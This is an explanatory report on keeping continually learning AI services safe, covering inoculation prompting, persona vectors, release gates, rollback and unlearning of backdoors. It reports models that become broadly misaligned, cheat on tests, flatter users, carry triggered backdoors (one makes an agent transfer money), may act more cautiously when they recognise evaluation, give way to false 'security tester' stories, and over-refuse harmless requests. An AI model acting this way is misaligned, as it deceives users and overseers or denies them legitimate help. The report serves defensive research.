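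Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before it had any harmful training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the block may simply have prevented learning.

Other findings fit the explanation less well. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction of misalignment that carries over between models, and argue that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did find persona features involved in the effect in four open models. But training on human-written documents did not reliably cause the effect, while training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. *Follow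 the Gradient* (2026) describes another proposal, that a general change fits the data with less error than a narrow one and is more stable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still called the cause contested.

Stopping training earlier can help prevent broad misalignment, whatever causes it. Schreiber and Goldstein saw such misalignment in seven training runs. In five of them, an earlier saved version had learned at least 90% of the coding task without measurable misalignment. But a service that trains continuously has no obvious stopping point, and the early version of one large model still behaved like the fully trained one when given adversarial prompts.

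### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If the prompt already asks for a bad answer, the model can learn to give it without changing how it behaves in general. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the system prompt of every training example and removed it after training. In GPT-4.1, this greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, one of which contained only eccentric tastes in art and music.

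The arithmetic of the simplified ratings attack shows why this can work. Training pushes a model toward an answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the answer's probability beforehand. Suppose a model gives a particular bad answer 1% of the time normally and 90% of the time when told to misbehave. With the instruction, the push toward that answer is about a tenth as strong (0.10 rather than 0.99). The model can also learn to associate the bad behavior it still picks up with the instruction, which users will not normally type.

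GPT-4.1 still wrote insecure code after this training, because the instruction had targeted its general character and not the coding habit. The developer has to name a specific habit to suppress it. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that cheated by passing one visible test and failing on other inputs, using prompts that asked for such programs. When later prompted without that instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts.

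They also used the method against sycophancy. In their data, users proposed correct solutions to math problems and the model praised them, which taught it to agree with wrong solutions as well. Adding a note that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. The wording "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

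Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected the model better against learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four tests. A developer can therefore compare instructions before training, but has to know what behaviour to look for. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

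Most of these experiments trained models with 2 to 8 billion weights on ready-made answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation on a larger scale, in the company's own reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%. The paper adds that the instruction can also make a model try more bad strategies while it is learning.

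### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Later tests showed that some of these models behaved well only on ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added cues from the training data to the test questions. They also tested two more common remedies, mixing bad data with good and training on good data afterwards. The last row of this table comes from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026), which ran a similar test on small inoculated models.

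| Training | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | A request to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | A fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | A request to answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
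| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Bad advice with the "evil assistant" instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | The same instruction | 1.2% | 48.1% |

The instruction in the last row is an explicit request for malice, but harmless sentences can have a similar effect. A GPT-4.1 model that was inoculated during training on insecure code also gave misaligned answers when its system prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that even "You write secure code" could bring the misbehaviour back.

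To find out why some prompts have this effect, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations just before it answered. Prompts brought back more misbehaviour when they produced activations similar to those during inoculated training. In the 7-billion-weight model, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. A developer could use this to look for dangerous cues that share no words with the training prompt, though the study does not show that similar activations cause the misbehaviour.

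The first two rows of the table are the most worrying for a service that learns from its users, because the model still learned from the bad examples even though good ones outnumbered them four to one. The same happened with the simulated therapy users of Williams and colleagues, where a large majority of the examples were also good.

### Steering toward a trait to avoid learning it

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic used a direction in the model's activations instead of a written instruction. To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it. The direction is

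*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

The assistant axis, which Lu and colleagues used to limit drift within a conversation, is a direction of the same kind.

The vector can flag suspicious data before training. For each example, the developer compares the training answer with the one the model would have given by itself:

score = (*h*(training answer) − *h*(model's own answer)) · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

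where *h* stands for the average activations over an answer. If the training answer lies at 4 along the direction and the model's own answer lies at 1.5, the score is 2.5, which suggests that training on this example would strengthen the trait. A high average across a data set is a warning about the whole set.

This comparison works better for ready-made answers than for ratings, because the model itself wrote the answers that users rate. For ratings, a developer could instead compare the answers users approved with those they rejected. If the approved answers were consistently more sycophantic, training on the ratings would probably make the model more sycophantic, even if no single answer looked bad.

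The same vector can also protect the model during training. At every word, the program replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and it stops when training ends. This pushes the model toward the trait the developer wants to avoid. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the added vector supplies the shift needed to fit the data, so training does not have to build it into the weights.

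The Anthropic researchers tested steering during training on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. This method limited the growth of the traits and did less harm to the models' general knowledge than steering the finished models away from them.

Riché and colleagues compared this method with inoculation prompting, a KL penalty and other methods in nine set-ups, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each data set taught one wanted trait and one unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports, so a method that blocked all learning would fail. Among the existing methods, inoculation prompting and steering had the best average balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, and the KL penalty did worst.

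Inoculation failed when an instruction could not bring out the unwanted trait. For example, safety-trained models refused to produce hate speech even when told to, so the instruction did not reduce what they learned from hateful examples. Steering worked in two of the three set-ups where instructions could not bring out the trait. Inoculation may also fail against feedback that gradually weakens refusals, because a model that still refuses firmly will also refuse when instructed to comply in the training prompt.

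Riché and colleagues propose first training a small add-on to produce the bad behaviour. The developer attaches it to the model and keeps it unchanged while a second add-on learns from the mixed data, then removes the first. The basic version of this method strongly suppressed unwanted traits and left fewer cues that could bring them back, but the models also learned less of what they were meant to learn. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait left more of these cues, and the margins of error were wide throughout.

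### Confining a lesson to a removable part

Gradient routing controls which weights an example can change. The program computes the gradient as usual and multiplies it by a mask:

*g*(part) ← *m* · *g*(part).

A training example can change a given part of the network when the mask *m* is 1, but not when it is 0. According to *Gradient Routing* (2024), the mask can differ for every document or even every word. A developer could reserve a block of weights, let texts about dangerous viruses change only that block, and delete it before release.

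The researchers found that a block can also absorb similar material that nobody has labelled. This matters because the method would be of little use if every dangerous text needed a label. A likely reason is that once the block handles a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject leave less error for the rest of the network to correct. Inoculation works on the same principle.

In tests, deleting the block removed much of the targeted ability but also made the model somewhat worse on other text. The language models were small, with fewer than a billion weights. A live service could let each batch of feedback change only a separate block until it had checked the batch, then delete the block if the lesson was bad. This would be easier than removing the lesson from all the shared weights, but deleting the block would also remove any good lessons from the same batch.

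### Making safety hard to train away

Some researchers have tried to make a model's safety behaviour more durable. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues showed that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. They trained models with 7 billion weights on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and separately limited how far later fine-tuning could change the opening words. Both measures helped in their tests. Later work suggests that training a model to refuse partway through an answer protects better against tricks that force a harmful opening than against fine-tuning on harmful examples.

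Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them. At each step, the program makes a copy of the model, trains the copy on harmful data, and adjusts the original so that the copy would have stayed safe. Training minimises

*L*(θ) + λ · *H*(attack(θ)),

where *L* measures the loss of ordinary ability, *H* measures the harm the attacked copy can do, and λ sets the balance. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported that an 8-billion-weight model trained in this way withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, though it lost some of its general ability.

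In independent tests, Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack, such as different training settings or a different order of examples, could defeat the protection. The simulated attacks had apparently not prepared the model for slightly different ones. A model that resisted all further training would also be hard to improve through honest feedback.

Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts and showed no measurable loss of other abilities. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment, because it requires pretraining a model from scratch. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay, describes filtering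 as the strongest current defence against hostile fine-tuning.

The essay also argues that filtering protects much less once a system can learn while in use, because the system may come across the removed material in documents, searches or conversations. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A system that learns can keep that information and combine it with what it learns later.

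An attacker could also supply the material in pieces. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole data set before training starts, but a filter on live conversations may receive only one harmless-looking fragment at a time. If the system stores what it learns as text, a filter can at least check the accumulated notes.

Filtering also does little to protect most of the behaviour that user feedback weakens, because a model doesn't need secret knowledge to flatter someone, leave out a warning or accept a made-up story about a security test.

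### What carries over to live feedback

Most of these methods need the developer to know something about the bad data in advance. Inoculation needs a description of the behaviour, a persona vector needs a specified trait, and gradient routing needs at least some labelled examples. The researchers had this information because they had built or chosen the data, usually for a single training run. The developer of a live service may not have it, because praise for a flattering answer comes in the same form as praise for a good one.

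A developer could still take precautions against known kinds of harm. OpenAI knows that thumbs-up ratings favour flattery, so before training it could add an instruction to every rated conversation telling the model to flatter, without working out which ratings are bad. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of the intended skills when they added such instructions to clean data, though one model became worse at following instructions. The developer could add the instruction after collecting the answers, so users wouldn't have to see it.

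The rated answers would also be the model's own, which may make inoculation more reliable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies, using either its own answers or another model's. When it learned from its own, harmless cues no longer brought back broad misalignment, and the exact training instruction did so in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when it learned from the other model's. Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit. The benefit may also be smaller in a live service, which would add the instruction after the answers were written, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote its answers with the instruction already in place.

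Poisoning is a harder case, but Tan and colleagues blocked a backdoor without knowing its trigger. During training, they told the model that it was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". General instructions that did not mention a trigger worked much less well. The story about being a licensed security tester contains no unusual token. Even if inoculation kept the model from applying that lesson to other requests, anyone who told the same story would supply the cue most likely to bring it back.

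Frequent updates add another difficulty. Safety training now usually comes last, which the essay on continual learning calls a "last-mover advantage". A system loses that advantage if it keeps learning after release. The essay suggests a small dose of character training before each new version, perhaps daily. In the OpenAI researchers' tests, about 200 good examples were enough to suppress emergent misalignment from insecure code, so such repairs could take little training. But the repairs may also hide the problem, since GPT-4o still gave some misaligned answers to questions with coding cues after 10,000 good examples.

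## How can an update be checked before and after release?

A repair can hide a problem without removing it, so developers have to test each new version, however carefully they trained it. They already do this for ordinary releases, but if a system keeps learning, the test results soon apply to a version that people no longer use.

### When a safety test expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain the problem. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives little help with exploiting known weaknesses and writes secure code by default. If its weights are frozen, these findings hold until the next release. If CodeBot learns from its users, it may know far more about exploits six months later because security researchers have discussed them with it for good reasons.

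The updated model may also refuse less often. Some users respond to a refusal by saying they are security professionals. If most of them are telling the truth, a model trained to satisfy users learns that people who push back are usually honest, and it gives way sooner. The story about being a licensed security tester would then work on CodeBot even though nobody had planted it.

A developer can't predict from the date of such an evaluation when its result will stop being valid, because safety can collapse suddenly, as it did in the service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated. The Initiative describes the evaluation as having a "half-life", but that term suggests a steady decay.

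Testing more often helps, but a model that learns from all its conversations also learns from the testers' conversations. The Initiative warns that such a model might learn to recognise formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones. A developer can reduce this risk by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data.

The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the loss of a "last-mover advantage" when users' feedback can change a model after safety training. The same problem affects testing, since feedback can also change the model after it has been tested. According to the essay, this is much more dangerous if updates can move the system arbitrarily far from the tested version and nobody can read what it has learned.

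Stored memories can make a test outdated even if the weights stay the same, since an agent with months of memories may behave differently from the fresh copy that testers saw. Testers could invent an equally large memory, but according to the essay, it is much harder to imitate how one remembered event led to the next. They could instead regularly audit copies of the live agent, which would be expensive.

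According to the essay, companies may keep agents that learn freely mostly in-house and release frozen snapshots about as often as they can test them thoroughly. Users would again get the model that testers had examined, but they would wait longer for improvements. Continual learning could also improve safety, because a developer who notices a new failure could quickly retrain the system to correct it.

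### What a release gate does

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. The developer freezes the candidate, tests it on a hidden set of safety prompts that never appear in training, and compares the results with those of a reference model. If the candidate passes, the developer releases it to a small share of users first, monitors their conversations for harmful answers, and rolls back to an earlier version if too many appear. The gate must also be able to stop a release. OpenAI's checks did not stop the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

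For systems that keep learning, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests adding a drift bound, which would trigger a new evaluation whenever the model had moved a set distance from its tested state, and an update log, which would record in detail what the model has learned. The Initiative admits that neither idea is fully developed. Like a KL limit, a drift bound would need separate limits for safety behaviour.

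### How small permitted losses add up

Two equally safe versions rarely get exactly the same score, so a gate has to tolerate small losses. Suppose it lets the refusal rate fall by up to 0.1 percentage points compared with the previous version. At one update every five hours, there are 144 updates in 30 days, and the total permitted loss is

144 × 0.1 = 14.4 percentage points.

If each update is compared only with the previous version, small permitted losses can add up. With a permitted loss of 0.1 points per update, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests could fall to 84.6% after a month of 144 updates while passing every check. Comparing every update with the same fixed reference, as with the KL limit, keeps the total permitted loss at 0.1 points.

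Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug may be slightly worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They scored the software on sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it raised one score and lowered the other by no more than 5 points.

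In one simulation, each update the manufacturer proposed lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the score that fell alternating from one update to the next. Every two updates therefore lowered both scores by 1.25 points. When the gate compared each update only with the latest approved version, it kept approving them, and both scores ended well below where they had started. In the same way, a developer could gradually lower both the share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers.

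Comparing every update with the first version can also fail. In another simulation, the updates improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The gate that compared each update with the first version did about as badly as one that approved everything, presumably because even the poor updates were better than the weak original.

Feng and colleagues' stricter policies compare each candidate with every version approved so far. Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate has risen from 99% to 99.9%, and the gate allows a drop of 0.1 points. A gate that compares candidates only with the original version would accept a rate as low as 98.9%, while one that also compares them with the improved version would require at least 99.8%.

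### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a candidate answers *n* harmful prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The developer therefore needs 2,995 prompts. But the 5% risk of error applies to each test, so across 144 tests an unsafe version has many chances to pass by luck. The simplest remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted risk by the number of tests. This lowers the risk allowed per test to 0.05/144, or about 0.035%, and raises the number of prompts needed for each test to about 8,000.

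That figure holds only if earlier results have not influenced later updates. The developer can ensure this by using new prompts every time, but good test data is expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a study with co-authors from the US Food and Drug Administration, examines what happens when a developer reuses the same hidden set. Even if the developer sees only "pass" or "fail", it learns a little about the test from each result and may design the next update accordingly.

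Each test has two possible results, so the number of possible histories doubles with each test. Over 144 updates, there are 2¹⁴⁴ − 1 combinations of a history and the candidate that might follow it. Applying the correction to all of them raises the number of prompts to about 103,000.

| How the developer tests | Prompts per update | Different prompts needed | Answers to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 2,995 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
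| 144 updates, new prompts each time | About 8,000 | About 1.15 million | About 1.15 million |
| 144 updates, same hidden prompts | About 103,000 | About 103,000 | About 15 million |

Reusing prompts avoids writing new ones but requires judging many more answers. The correction is also stricter than necessary, because successive updates resemble each other and most of the possible histories never happen. Feng, Pennello and colleagues propose procedures that account for this and pass an approved update's share of the permitted risk to later updates. In their experiments, these procedures approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the risk of approving a bad one.

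Requiring zero failures would block many good updates. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass the 2,995-prompt test only 22% of the time and the 8,000-prompt test only 2% of the time. Many models also start far above the limit. The Qwen2.5-7B model that Bach and colleagues tested started at 2.1%.

A gate for such a model has to allow some failures and test for an increase. The model would fail about 63 of 2,995 prompts, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 8 in either direction. A loss of 0.1 percentage points would add three failures, so detecting it reliably would take far more prompts.

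These calculations are valid only if the prompts are independent and the answers are judged correctly. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 requests provides little evidence about other requests. If an automatic judge misses half of all harmful answers, a perfect score on 2,995 prompts shows only that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

A long record of safe updates does not justify less testing. Souly and colleagues took versions of the open model Pythia from different points in its pretraining and added poisoned data to their training. After four poisoned batches, every version had learned the backdoor well, regardless of how much clean text it had already been trained on.

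### The prompts that nobody tests

The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the test. Suppose one harmful prompt in 10,000 contains the story about being a licensed security tester, and a new version complies with every prompt that contains it. A random sample of 2,995 harmful prompts would have a 74% chance of including none with the story. If the trigger is a secret word that only the attacker uses, no random sample will contain it.

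The attacker has good reason to choose a request that a developer is unlikely to test. The developer can add separate tests for the stories they expect, but showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes another 2,995 varied prompts for each story.

Honest users also change what they ask. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods of controlling errors over many updates work only if the data distribution stays the same. A developer can replace old test prompts with recent ones, but then has to run the reference model on the new prompts too, so that the scores are comparable.

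A harmful lesson can also be inactive during the test. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) studies planted behaviour that appears only after somebody fine-tunes the released model on an ordinary task. In one test with 3,000 steps of such fine-tuning, the planted behaviour appeared 72% of the time without a defence. The paper's defence, which uses the released model's safe behaviour to preview each change to the weights and penalise unsafe changes, reduced the rate to 0%, with 5.2% over-refusal. On a service that keeps learning, an update made up of harmless lessons could therefore activate a harmful one that passed an earlier test, so the developer has to repeat the full safety test even when the new data looks clean.

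### An algorithm that can decline to update

In a Seldonian algorithm, the gate is part of the learning procedure. The algorithm returns a new model only if the model passes a safety test, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a preprint of work that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019, traces the idea to earlier algorithms for digital marketing, whose users chose a minimum level of performance and how certain they wanted to be of reaching it. The general guarantee is

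Pr( *g*(result) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here *g* measures how far the result exceeds the permitted level of harm, and δ is the accepted risk of returning an unsafe model. Returning no model counts as safe, but for a live service it means keeping the current version, so the guarantee is useful only if that version is safe.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied this to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit, using a multiplier that adjusts during training, like the one described earlier for a safety floor. To allow for uncertainty, they made the limit stricter in training than in the final test.

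The final test uses prompts that the researchers kept out of training. It calculates an upper estimate of the average cost:

upper estimate = average cost + *t* · *s* / √*m*,

where *m* is the number of test prompts, *s* is how much the cost varies between answers, and *t* depends on the chosen confidence. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.3, *s* is 3 and the developer wants 90% confidence, which makes *t* about 1.3. With 400 prompts, the upper estimate is about −0.11 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, it is about +0.09 and the algorithm returns nothing, although the average cost is the same.

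The researchers tested the method on models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. In 30 trials with the smallest model and an accepted risk of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment shows that the training worked but not how well the test stops an unsafe model.

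They also compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average harm score but has no final test. In one run at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more harmless on 46% of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29%. It also preferred the new method for helpfulness, by 55% to 30%, so the stricter constraint did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

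The guarantee depends on the cost model, so if poisoned ratings have trained the cost model to score some kind of harmful answer as harmless, the language model can pass the test and still give such answers. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users' prompts stay the same after release, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The accepted risk, δ, applies to each update separately. At 10% per update, up to 14 of 144 updates could be unsafe on average, so a service that updated this often would need a much lower δ.

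### Watching a limited release

A limited release exposes the new version to requests that no tester thought of. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received it, a failure that affected one user in a million each week would occur about 12 times a week. But someone has to recognise those failures, and users who receive a flattering or dangerously compliant answer may be pleased with it. An attacker can also wait for the full release before using her trigger.

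Frequent updates leave little time to observe each version. If a developer wants to watch each version for two days and a new one is ready every five hours, nine newer versions will be ready before the two days are over. The developer can either release only every tenth version or release new versions before it has finished observing the old ones.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that developers will one day also be able to monitor the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, a program could check them after every batch of training and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. But the Initiative says that current methods describe fixed models, and that no mature tools exist for tracking a feature as a model keeps learning.

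### What rollback can undo

Restoring an earlier version is the most reliable repair if the developer knows when the harmful training began and kept a copy from before it. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an exact form of rollback, in which the developer restores the last version before the attack and repeats the later training with clean data. This produces the weights the model would have had without the attack. The computation required grows with the amount of training to be repeated.

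Suppose a developer discovers that an attack began 20 days ago. If the developer updates the model every five hours, restoring the version from before the attack discards 96 updates, including everything useful the model learned from honest users in that time. OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2025 when it decided how far to roll back GPT-4o.

Retraining can recover some of the useful lessons, but only if the developer can find the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that any poison left in the data reintroduces the backdoor. According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, retraining could fail even after researchers removed 80% of the manipulated data, which had made up only 1% of the training set. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents, removing 80% would leave 250, which was enough to create a backdoor in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues.

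If a service learns from its own conversations, removing an attacker's ratings and repeating the training won't give exactly the model that would have existed without the attack. After the attack began, other users were rating answers from a model it had already changed, and those answers remain in the data. A cautious developer might discard all the feedback from after the attack began and collect it again.

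Rolling back the weights also doesn't remove any memories the bad version saved. If someone knows which record is at fault, this problem is easier to fix. In *MemPoison*, deleting the planted record restored clean answers in more than 90% of cases.

### Why unlearning is unreliable

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without repeating the training. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual adjustment so that the model becomes worse at reproducing the unwanted examples. Unlearning would let a developer keep the 96 updates and remove only the attacker's part.

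Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The test was generous, since a real developer would rarely find all the poisoned examples. None removed every kind of poisoning as well as retraining did.

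Results depended heavily on the attack. When poisoned pictures had lowered the classifier's general accuracy to 69.6%, further training on clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. Further training usually failed against attacks on specific targets. Gradient ascent worked against some attacks, but in the test of general accuracy it left the classifier no more accurate than chance.

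Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more steps. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights at right angles to the changes that clean examples produce, so more clean training hardly reverses the shift. This would explain why some backdoors fade only slowly even as clean data keeps arriving.

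A developer may also wrongly believe that unlearning has worked. The standard check tests whether an outsider could still tell that the removed examples had been in the training data, and most of the eight methods did well on it. The researchers then used a more sensitive check. They had hidden random noise in some training examples, and they found traces of that noise in the model whichever method they used.

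Later studies also report mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) found that success at removing poison from image classifiers varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a method based on gradient ascent achieved nearly 85% recovery in models that summarise text, compared with 100% for full retraining. Full retraining took only 18 minutes, so a developer of such a small model could retrain it instead. Retraining a large language model takes far longer, and an 85% recovery could leave an attacker with a usable backdoor.

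Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They fine-tuned an agent with 8 billion weights to have a backdoor that made it, for example, transfer money when a certain place name appeared. Acting as the defender, they then planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew and trained the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor would disappear too.

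Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the defender's planted action instead. After the defender trained the second backdoor away, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. If the attacker had planted several backdoors together, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but training it away still removed most of the rest.

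These results are more encouraging than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, but Huang and colleagues could measure success only because they had planted the original backdoor themselves and knew its trigger. A developer facing a real attacker would not know which trigger to test for. The researchers also found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model that behaved normally, and they did not establish whether later training could bring the attack back.

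## How can a wanted change be told from a harmful one?

Release gates, rollback and unlearning all require the developer to know which changes were bad. That can be hard to tell even when nobody has lied, because a model that refuses less may have become more useful, less safe, or both.

Over-refusal is a fault. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, quote a message that ended "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish." Llama-3-8B refused to respond, saying that its answer might seem discriminatory. A user who gives that refusal a thumbs down is right, and the developer should want the model to learn from the rating. But a user who is refused help with building a bomb may also give a thumbs down. The prompts differ, but the ratings are identical, so they don't help the model learn which refusal was the mistake.

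### Testing for both faults

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell from this figure alone whether Astra also refuses honest security work more often. OpenAI's *evaluations hub* therefore describes two scores, one for avoiding unsafe answers and one for complying with harmless requests.

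Leaving out the second score can make a cautious model look better than it is. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often by default than their predecessors. The paper's harm scale put refusals in the lowest category, so the Claude models' low harm scores partly reflected how often they refused.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both faults in 21 openly available models, most of them older. The two faults were almost unrelated across the models, with a correlation of −0.03. The table shows results for five of the models on one set of test prompts.

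| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both tests and Airavata did badly on both, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and also in how suspicious a request must look before they refuse it. Distinguishing them better can reduce both unsafe answers and over-refusal, but if a developer only changes the threshold for refusing, reducing one increases the other.

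Anthropic's recent releases look more like a change of threshold. The table combines results from the system cards (the safety reports a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. The API, through which other companies' software uses the model, was tested without a system prompt. Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, adds one.

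| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful answers to harmful requests, API | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful answers to harmful requests, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 2.54% | 0.55% | 1.21% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 3.66% | 0.47% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 3.06% | 0.59% | 0.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 5.33% | 0.34% | 0.47% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, over-refusal on the API fell by about a quarter of a percentage point and harmful answers rose by just over one point. Over-refusal was already near zero in Fable 5, but harmful answers rose by more than two points in Fable 5.1. By contrast, Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on security tests in its coding tool, but also refused more harmless ones. The company does not attribute any of these changes to users' feedback.

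The system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47% without any change to the weights, but with it the model refused about one harmless request in 300. According to Anthropic, changes to the same prompt also largely fixed some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 discussed suicide and self-harm. A company that uses the model through the API has to write comparable instructions itself.

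Tests of single requests can miss failures that develop over a conversation. Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the longer simulated conversations on the API. The system prompt raised that to 94%. The test of longer conversations was small, so the 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points.

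The measurements can also change when the model doesn't. In July, Anthropic's figures implied that Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 1.49% of harmful requests on Claude.ai. The September figures put it at 0.46%, and Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations. That gap is nearly as large as the API difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every answer and found that the judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance, which makes the harmful-compliance score less reliable even though it matters more for safety.

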